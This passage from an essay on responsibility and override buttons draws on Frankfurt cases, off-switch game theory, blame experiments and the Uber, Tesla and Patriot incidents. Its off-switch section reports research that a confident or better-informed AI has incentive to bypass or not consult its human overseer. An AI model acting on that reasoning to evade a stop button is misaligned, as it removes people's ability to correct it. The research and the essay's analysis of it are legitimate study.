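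A gap of that kind may not worry anyone, since nobody needs to answer for a safe stop. Jiang and Naumov consider only bad outcomes. By their standard, the working stop button leaves no gap but produces *diffusion*, in which several agents are responsible and each can blame another. Cutting the wire removes the diffusion because only the program is then responsible, but few engineers would call that an improvement. Jiang and Naumov also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can check every arrangement for gaps, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order.

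Responsibility gaps for bad outcomes appear when two people share the override. Suppose the program has already failed and the shuttle stops only if two operators both press, one after the other. If the first operator doesn't press, nobody is responsible for the collision, because she could not have guaranteed the second press and the second operator could do nothing without the first. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, close such gaps by asking who could have prevented the gap itself. If the first operator had pressed, the second would have been responsible for any collision, so the first operator has second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once in turn, closing a gap never requires going beyond the nth order.

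Real operators also lack information. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which would give him the outcome he wants. Naumov and Tao follow earlier writers in requiring that the agent *know* her strategy. This requirement would excuse an operator who could not see the pedestrian.

These games treat the operator as someone who may or may not press, while the equation P = 1 if B = 0 and R = 1 treats her as a piece of equipment. This difference matters for de la Torre Dwyer's finite-state-machine objection that Frankfurt's intervener has no agency. He addresses the *leeway incompatibilist*, who thinks that responsibility requires open alternatives and that determinism rules them out. He argues that the models Frankfurt's story needs conflict with this person's beliefs. In a diagram of the shuttle, the equation is a single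 arrow from "the program fails to brake" to "the operator presses". Someone who believes that agents have open alternatives would draw a second arrow, to "she does not press".

The second arrow restores an alternative possibility by giving the operator her agency back, but she would determine whether the shuttle ran on. The program still has no strategy that guarantees this outcome, so it lacks regulative control over it. The change therefore does little for a defender of PAP who wants the alternative to be within the agent's own power.

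### A program that waits for its operator

In all these models, the program acts as it would if nobody were watching. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that takes the possibility of being overridden into account. A robot can carry out an action at once without consulting its human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. It tries to maximise the human's payoff but is unsure what that payoff is.

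Suppose the shuttle's program can either drive over a foggy crossing or wait for the operator to decide. Driving on is worth 10 to the operator if the crossing is clear and −30 if someone is on it, and stopping is worth 0. The program estimates an 80 per cent chance that the crossing is clear. If it drives on without asking, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it waits and the operator always decides correctly, she lets it drive on only when the crossing is clear, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 6 more than driving on without asking.

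The advantage shrinks if the operator makes mistakes. The table assumes that she is equally likely to make the wrong decision whether or not the crossing is clear. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people err more often when little is at stake.)

| | Program 80% sure the crossing is clear | Program certain it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on without asking | 2 | 10 |
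| Wait, operator never errs | 8 | 10 |
| Wait, operator errs 10% of the time | 6.6 | 9 |
| Wait, operator errs 50% of the time | 1 | 5 |

The uncertain program should wait unless the operator errs more than about 43 per cent of the time. The certain program gains nothing by waiting and loses if she makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot unsure whether its action is good or bad has a positive incentive to leave the switch working if the human is rational, while a robot that is certain has a reason to bypass anyone less than perfectly rational. They don't think bypassing is always wrong, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

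Suppose the crossing is clear, the program waits, and the operator leaves the switch alone. The unused override has still changed what the program did. With nobody in the control room, the uncertain program would have driven straight on, since 2 is better than 0. So the operator, unlike Black, affects what the program does without intervening. The program may still be responding to reasons, because the operator's inaction is good evidence that the crossing is clear.

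The result assumes that the operator knows at least as much as the program. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code it has obtained suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

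| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an AI that shares all the human's goals and works with a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A shuttle is in this kind of situation if its radar works through fog and the operator supervising it has only camera images.

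It is unclear how often real systems resemble the uncertain program. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most treat their goals as settled, which would put them in the right-hand column of the shuttle table. It concedes that rewarding deference in training might make it stable anyway.

### Replaying a program's luck

An engineer can vary a program's evidence about its operator to find out whether the operator influenced it. If the program samples its commands, a different result might just reflect different random draws, so the engineer needs to keep the draws the same and change only the evidence.

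In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) treat the sampler as part of a causal model. The next token depends on the model's probabilities and on random numbers that they can regenerate. They change a word in the output and let the model continue with the same random numbers as before. Reusing the seed is not enough if the edited text goes back in as a new prompt, because the random numbers would then be used for different tokens. So they store the state of the random number generator at every step.

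In one test, a model had written a story about a Captain Lyra, who ends up alone and full of regret. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and reran the model with the same random numbers. The story began the same way, but Maeve's lost love returned. Since only the name had been changed, it caused the different ending. An engineer could similarly delete the line that describes the operator to the shuttle's program and rerun it with the same random numbers. If the program still brakes, the operator was irrelevant to that stop, as Black was to Jones's action.

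Suppose, as before, that the program brakes for a pedestrian with a probability of 0.73 and for a plastic bag with a probability of 0.27. Two samplers each pick the first command on their list if a random draw is below that command's probability. One always lists *brake* first, and the other lists the more likely command first. Both give every command the same probability, but for the same draw they can produce different commands if the pedestrian is replaced by a bag.

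| Draw | *Brake* always first: pedestrian / bag | Likelier command first: pedestrian / bag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | brake / brake | brake / go |
| 0.41 | brake / go | brake / go |
| 0.90 | go / go | go / brake |

With a draw of 0.90, the second sampler drives at the pedestrian but would have braked for the bag. Chatzi and colleagues choose a method that excludes such reversals. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. When the probabilities change, it keeps the original token unless that token has become less likely relative to some other. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that other samplers would give different answers and cite work arguing that this kind of stability does not suit every purpose.

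For a particular shuttle, the installed code determines which answer is correct. But a programmer could swap one sampler for the other without changing how often the shuttle brakes for anything. It would be strange if that changed how much blame the program deserved for hitting someone. The probabilities seem a better basis for judging how the program responds to reasons, and the replay is more useful for finding what influenced a single run.

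### What the modeller has to decide

Even a complete model needs moral judgements as inputs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce blame when the better action was costly, because we don't usually blame people for refusing to give up their lives to save someone else. They multiply blame by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the better action and a larger N gives costs less weight. They call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective". Suppose an emergency stop would have thrown some standing passengers to the floor, at a cost of 2. An operator who could certainly have prevented the collision then has a blameworthiness of 0.8 if N = 10, but 0.5 if N = 4.

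Who counts as responsible can also depend on when the modeller starts the model. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car. Jiang and Naumov model this as a choice by each driver between braking and continuing. The uncle could have guaranteed no collision by driving on, but the lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did. So in this model the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver is not, although the uncle was trying to obey the law. A model that began a minute earlier could include the lorry driver's choice of how closely to follow, which would give him a way to prevent the collision too.

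The same is true of the dead button. In a model that begins when the pedestrian steps out, the operator has no way to prevent the collision. If we add an earlier move in which an engineer can test the button and keep the shuttle in the depot, the engineer has a strategy that guarantees the pedestrian's safety. So do the shuttle's owner, who can cancel the service, and the pedestrian, who can stay at home. All three are alike in the equations, so to pick out the engineer we need to know whose job it was to test the button.

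## Experiments on how people assign blame

The equations don't distinguish the engineer who should have tested the stop button from the pedestrian who could have stayed at home, but most people would see the difference at once. Psychologists and experimental philosophers study such judgements by giving people short stories that differ in one detail and asking them to rate how much blame each character deserves. The ratings show how people use words like "blame" and "could have" and give some idea of what a jury might do, but they can't settle who is responsible, because most people may be wrong about that.

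### Bill and the hijackers

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether people blame someone who had no other option. In their story, Bill discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize the plane home, give Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank, and he does.

In some versions, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and feels no reluctance when the order comes. In others, he has forgiven Frank and is appalled by the order. Going by his other work, Frankfurt would say that only the willing Bill *identifies* with the killing.

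The pressure on Bill also varied. In the mildest version, the three hijackers are nervous, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he might be able to shoot one of them. In a harsher version, eight hijackers have four machine guns pointed at Bill and will kill him, Frank and ten others if he refuses. Some philosophers objected that a person can refuse even then, so a second experiment added a "compliance drug". Under the drug, Bill watches his own hand raise the pistol and feels like a puppet.

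The participants were undergraduates in philosophy classes, 72 in the first experiment and 48 in the second. They rated Bill's responsibility for the death from 1 to 7. Another 48 students read versions that did not say whether Bill was willing and rated how free he was to do otherwise.

| | Three hijackers | Eight hijackers | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's freedom to do otherwise | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |
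| Responsibility of the willing Bill | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Responsibility of the unwilling Bill | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

(When nobody put any pressure on Bill, he scored 6.63 for freedom and 6.44 for responsibility.)

Participants held the willing Bill a point more responsible than the unwilling one, even when he was drugged. Woolfolk and colleagues conclude that ordinary judgements may sometimes agree with compatibilism. But the willing Bill's rating of 3.25 is below the middle of the scale, and only about eight people read each version of the second experiment.

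The drug is also a poor stand-in for Black because it moves Bill's hand, while Black has no part in what Jones does. Fischer and Ravizza would say that the drugged Bill lacks guidance control, however much he wants Frank dead. The experiment is therefore a better test of Frankfurt's ideas about identification than of his argument against PAP.

Some participants may also have doubted the story. The experimenters asked them to suspend disbelief about the drug, and a freedom rating of 1.98 suggests that most did. However, one group of students rated Bill's freedom and another rated his responsibility, so some of those who blamed the drugged Bill may have thought he could have resisted.

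Miller and Feltz (2011), in *Frankfurt and the folk*, used stories closer to Frankfurt's own. In two studies, participants judged agents who lacked the relevant alternatives to be responsible, blameworthy and at fault for both bad actions and bad consequences. Cova's survey about the security guard had similar results and tested this more clearly, because the same people judged whether he could have avoided the theft and whether he was responsible for it.

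According to Ota (2021), recent studies show that people widely share Frankfurt's judgement about such cases. Some philosophers reply that this doesn't matter, because intuitive judgements have never served as evidence in philosophy. Ota rejects this reply as a literal claim about Frankfurt cases, and it seems hard to maintain, since the direct argument against PAP starts from an immediate judgement about Jones. The surveys make it less likely that only philosophers with a theory to defend judge Jones responsible. They don't help with the dilemma defence, which concerns whether the story is coherent and fair to incompatibilists.

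### A standby human and a standby machine

When the shuttle's program fails to brake and the operator does not press a working button, both have failed. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied how people assign blame in such cases and in the reverse case, where a machine fails to correct a human.

Each car in the stories has a primary driver and a standby driver, whose job is to watch and intervene if the primary driver makes a mistake. In a *missed intervention*, the primary driver heads towards a pedestrian and the standby driver does not swerve. In a *bad intervention*, the primary driver is on a safe course and the standby driver steers into a pedestrian.

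The researchers recruited 786 Americans online for one study and 779 for another. Each participant read about one kind of car and rated, on a 100-point scale, how blameworthy each party was and how far it had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were so similar that the researchers pooled them. These are the average ratings of the standby driver:

| Standby driver | Missed intervention, study 1 | Missed intervention, study 2 | Bad intervention, study 1 | Bad intervention, study 2 |
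|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, behind a machine | 72.7 | 70.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| Machine, behind a human | 53.5 | 48.5 | 83.9 | 78.2 |

Participants assigned almost as much blame to a machine that wrongly took over as to a human who did the same, but they assigned about 20 points less blame to a machine that failed to take over than to a human who failed to.

A machine also received less blame than a human when it was the primary driver, so the standby role does not explain this gap. Perceived skill does not explain it either, because participants rated humans and machines as equally competent.

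The second study also included cars with only one driver. A machine that drove into the pedestrian with no human on standby received a blame score of 75.6. Having a human on standby who failed to intervene lowered the machine's score by 16 points, to 59.5, although the machine had done the same thing. Human drivers, by contrast, scored 75.7 when driving alone and 72.8 with a machine on standby, a difference within the margin of error.

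This is hard to defend by appeal to guidance control. On Fischer's account, an idle standby doesn't affect whether the primary driver controlled its own failure, and that should hold for both humans and machines. Perhaps participants thought that a company selling a car with a human supervisor promises less than one selling a car that needs no supervisor, but the ratings don't show whether anyone reasoned this way.

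It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. In the second study, some participants rated the car and others its manufacturer, and the researchers combined the results. Awad and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted someone at the company to suffer for the death. Participants may instead have blamed the car only as we blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Both explanations are consistent with Battaglia's and Keshet's view that machines cannot be morally responsible.

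The gap between humans and machines shrank in later tests of missed interventions. Averaged over the primary and standby roles, it fell from about 17 points in the first two studies to 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. When the team then presented the original kind of accident as a newspaper report, the gap was 10.7 points among 375 readers but only 2.6 in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction was the same every time, so the effect is probably real, but it may be small in the population from which juries come.

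In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the research, researcher Iyad Rahwan predicts that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and therefore the manufacturers. "Absolve" seems too strong for machines that scored around 50 or 60 out of 100. Jurors also hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, while these participants read a short story alone.

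People may blame machines less than humans only when both have failed. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently and neither supervised the other. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that kept to it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. This agrees with the results for bad interventions, where only one driver had made a mistake.

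### Having an override, and having time to use it

The one-driver cars provide a rough estimate of how much blame an unused override adds. A passenger in a fully automated car scored 32.6 for the pedestrian's death, which is surprisingly high for someone who was not driving. A human on standby who failed to intervene scored 70.2. The estimate is rough because the human on standby had both the power to intervene and the job of doing so, while the passenger had neither.

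In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues varied whether the human had a manual mode, an option that returns control to the human. They found that the mere existence of this option leads people to blame the human more when the AI makes a mistake. *The Illusion of Control*, a summary from the American Council on Science and Health, describes a survey in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. Some read about a car with an override, and others about a car without one. When there was an override, participants saw the human as more of a cause and thought more about what she could have done, and both responses were associated with greater blame.

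People therefore seem to ignore whether a guard who steals a car could have done otherwise, but to care a great deal whether someone who fails to take the wheel could have. Cova and Naar's account predicts this difference, because stealing a car is an action and failing to take the wheel is an omission.

Blame also depends on which alternatives come to mind. In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger had people consider what an agent might have done before they judged him. People blamed him more after considering options from a large language model than after thinking of their own. The agent had the same options either way, so the extra blame came from how people imagined them. Similarly, a lawyer who lists everything a shuttle operator could have tried may make her seem guiltier without showing that she had any more control.

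In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for an override that comes too late, a question the manual-mode stories leave open. (This is Niek Beckers, not the Beckers who modelled Jones and Black.) The study had 250 participants. In every story, a car that has driven itself well for a long time meets an unfamiliar situation and demands that the driver take over immediately. She fails, and the car crashes. The driver had been watching the road, distracted for a short time, or distracted for longer. Some of the distracted drivers had chosen to use the entertainment system, while others had begun to daydream.

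Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated the distracted drivers' awareness of the situation about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to avoid the crash. But they did not blame the less able drivers any less. Even at the edge of the 99 per cent confidence interval, a driver who seemed 30 points less able would receive only about 7 points less blame. Participants also did not shift the blame to the vehicle or the manufacturer, which received roughly 65 and 56 points less than the driver.

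Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mismatch because they think responsibility should fall as ability falls. The results don't establish that, since someone who becomes unable to act by looking for a podcast may still be to blame, like the man who chose to get drunk. The daydreaming driver supports their view better. Watching a machine that almost never fails makes anyone's mind wander, yet participants blamed her about as much as the driver who had chosen to be distracted.

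### Approval, stop buttons and false choices

Lawyers and regulators often distinguish a human *in the loop*, who must approve each decision, from a human *on the loop*, who steps in only when necessary. Only the second arrangement resembles a Frankfurt case.

Lay people may not see much difference between a human in the loop and one on the loop. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first, 260 participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. The nurse's rating was very similar whether she was in the loop or on it. Taking her out of the loop changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Her rating presumably fell, since she no longer had any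 say. The AI system's rating hardly varied.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it failed them, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their blame of the nurse and the AI system did not detectably change. The conditions explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the staff and about 3 per cent for the board. Participants therefore seem to have judged the nurse mainly by whether she had a part in the decision, and much less by whether the arrangement gave her meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would think this a mistake, because on their view someone who can press a button may still have very little control.

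People who supervise machines also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights. Something went wrong in every flight, and the person then had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving different participants with six, four, two or one to choose from.

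In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, participants who had only ever had one action to select felt less responsible than the rest. Those with two, four or six felt about equally responsible.

This experiment resembles the case of the dead button. No participant could have saved the drone on the last flight by picking a different action, but some of the actions looked plausible. Participants seem to have felt responsible because they appeared to have a choice, not because they had any power over the crash. An operator who learned only that the shuttle had hit someone would presumably feel just as responsible whether the wire was broken or intact. She might feel very differently once she learned that the wire was broken, but the experiment did not test this.

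Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could make supervisors feel responsible by giving them options that accomplish nothing, and that these supervisors might then become scapegoats for failures they could not have prevented. Because people can feel responsible without having control, an operator's guilt is weak evidence that her override gave her any control.

### Determinism, chance and the blame a machine receives

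Ordinary people's views about determinism are harder to measure than their views about an override, because determinism is more abstract. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) asks readers to imagine a universe in which everything that happens is completely caused by what happened before. If Mia has a bagel for breakfast in that universe, the way things were just beforehand caused her to have it, what came before that caused things to be that way, and so on back to the beginning of the universe. Readers are then asked whether anyone in that universe can be morally responsible.

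Surveys point in different directions. In some, most participants judge that particular people in a deterministic world act freely and are responsible for what they do. Others suggest that people make the same judgment even about fated acts, provided that the agent remains the source of her act, which is close to Frankfurt's position. *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*, a 2025 paper by Carstensen and colleagues, supports the opposite view. Dualists think the mind is something more than the body, and physicalists do not, so their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on believing in a soul. List cites the paper as evidence that people ordinarily think of a free choice as one in which more than one option is open. The paper concerns free will, however, and people may blame an agent even if they deny that she is free.

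Many researchers also worry that participants don't take in what determinism means. Asking whether the agent could have done otherwise may not reveal the problem, because the question is ambiguous. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves discuss an *unconditional* ability in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, which someone has if she could have acted differently even with everything leading up to her decision unchanged. Determinism rules out that ability, but not a *conditional* one, such as Mia's ability to have toast if she had wanted it. A participant who says that Mia could have had toast may have misunderstood the story, or may have understood it and be thinking of the conditional ability.

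List reports that research on public opinion suggests people generally do not think AI systems have free will. Yet the participants who read about automated cars gave the machines a good deal of blame. If the same people hold both views, the blame they give machines does not require free will, which is another reason not to treat it as the kind of blame they give Bill.

The experiments on cars, drones and hospitals varied who was in control, but not whether the machine was deterministic or partly random. Randomness is hard to vary on its own because it usually changes the risk as well. For example, the greedy shuttle always brakes for the pedestrian, while the one that samples at a temperature of 1 drives on 27 per cent of the time. People would blame the sampling shuttle more simply because it is more dangerous.

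A fair test would describe two shuttles that each drive on at 27 out of 100 such crossings. A random draw would determine what one shuttle does each time, while the other would follow a fixed rule that responds to tiny differences in the camera image unrelated to the pedestrian. The experimenters would then have to ask the same participants whether each shuttle could have braked in exactly the same circumstances, and what they took "could" to mean.

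## Accidents, court cases and rules on override

Participants in these experiments learn from the story whether the human could have intervened, but after a real accident, investigators have to work this out from camera footage, sensor records and braking tests. The answer often depends on more than whether the brakes worked.

### The Tempe test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving program, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. She could take over at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. This is the closest real case to the example of the shuttle whose operator does not press a working stop button.

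The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The program | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down, though nothing blocks her view of Herzberg |
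| 3.9 | Predicts that Herzberg will travel along the next lane | Still looking down as the car comes out of a curve, 243 feet away |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Receives no alert |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Hears the first warning |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

The program classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. The delay gave the program time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began.

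The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer dressed like Herzberg, and the driver could see the officer when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. However, the NTSB accepts that even a careful driver might not have looked beyond her own lane while rounding the curve.

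The lower figure is cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds left after the curve. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. From 44 mph it needed about 70 feet to stop, so full braking could have started as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact. The difference could matter to an average driver. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* gives an average reaction time of 2.3 seconds, though without a source. Someone who first saw Herzberg after the curve and reacted at that speed would have braked 1.6 seconds before impact, which is too late by the NTSB's calculation but just in time by this one.

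Vasquez therefore had regulative control over the collision for as long as she could have looked up and braked in time. She had lost that control by the time she looked up. Her brakes worked, but in that last second they were little more use to her than a dead button. If she is responsible for the death, it is because she looked away earlier.

The backup driver looked at the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

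However, the NTSB also calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully as it proves reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the program driving. A few months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and its supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its program was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had in effect replaced an automatic override with a less reliable human one.

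The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. A county attorney, Polk (2019), found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She thought the collision video probably misrepresented what happened, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

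At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen once Uber had left her alone in the car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The timeline suggests that an attentive operator did not have to. It is harder to say whether people can stay attentive for a whole shift when they hardly ever have to intervene.

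### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph and then pressed the accelerator to reach 62, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025). He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told police at the scene that he had been driving and had run the stop sign, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

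The stop sign and the parked car were stationary, so a driver watching the road would presumably have had time to stop. A car braking hard from 62 mph needs about 50 metres to stop, a distance it covers in less than two seconds if nobody brakes. McGee said the car gave him no warning. The plaintiffs alleged that it had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet without alerting him, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*.

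McGee failed to use one override, the brake pedal, but did use another, the accelerator. According to SAN's *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*, Tesla maintained that pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot and that McGee was "solely at fault". The two sides disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking was still active at that point. If it was, the car's own override also failed, and if it wasn't, McGee had no backup when he bent down.

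A later crash in Texas shows more plainly how an override can do harm. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that a driver overrode Autopilot by pressing his Tesla's accelerator all the way down, and the car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

Before the trial, Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in its favour without a jury. She dismissed some claims but let the main ones go ahead. She wrote that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also thought that owners might have trouble finding Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that she thought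 a reasonable jury could find the design defective.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

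McGee, like Vasquez, had regulative control and lost it by looking down. Tesla could not have braked for him that night, but it had exercised control earlier, when it decided how the car would warn drivers and what would happen if they pressed the accelerator. This resembles the control over a risk that Himmelreich attributes to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. It is a plausible reason to hold the company partly responsible, even if McGee could easily have stopped.

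### What Tesla drivers say about their control

Vasquez and McGee may have been unusually careless. To study how people ordinarily supervise such cars, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology analysed 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta, all of whom could override the car. Their paper, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, examines whether this arrangement met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions: tracking human reasons and tracing responsibility to a person.

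Tracking failed when the technology reached its limits, for example in bad weather or on poorly maintained roads, and the car did not behave as safely as its driver expected. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were and which of the two systems they were using. An earlier study of Autopilot users, which Suryana and colleagues cite, found that long experience with a reliable system often led drivers to behave like passengers, and that some fell asleep at the wheel.

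These interviews make it harder to dismiss the two crashes as the fault of a couple of exceptionally bad drivers, but they don't show how common inattention is. The researchers recruited people largely through Tesla interest groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen its Beta users partly for their safety scores. The researchers also relied on what drivers remembered and believed, and didn't measure how quickly they could have taken over.

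If inattention is a normal response to reliable automation, it may be unfair to blame people for it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, reports a similar argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who expect crashes of automated cars to be so rare that nobody could reasonably demand that users stay attentive enough to step in before one. The argument fits a passenger in a nearly perfect car better than it fits Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch a program still under development, or McGee, who was holding his car well above its set speed.

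Nyholm thinks worries about responsibility gaps are often exaggerated. He describes an automated car as one partner in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage. He notes that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device she can't predict or control can still be responsible for the harm it does. But a supervisor who can't supervise well is a poor choice to answer for the whole collaboration, and the people who gave her the task may be more responsible.

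### A Patriot crew with a minute to decide

In March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and guides missiles towards them under a crew's supervision. Inattention by the crew was not the problem in this case.

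The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight for them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

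The crew launched the missile, so their decision was part of the actual sequence and this was not strictly an unused override. But in a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and said that the army had trained operators to trust the software. A crew that nearly always accepts the computer's classification is in much the same position as an operator who lets a machine carry on. The main difference is that this crew would have prevented the deaths by doing nothing.

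The crew had regulative control in one sense, since the Tornado would presumably have landed safely if they had held their fire. They also had far more time than Vasquez. But they had no evidence that the computer was wrong. Their battery had no link to the wider network that might have identified the aircraft, and their training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. It is hard to blame them for not saving the two men, because on the information they had, waiting seemed to put their own lives at risk.

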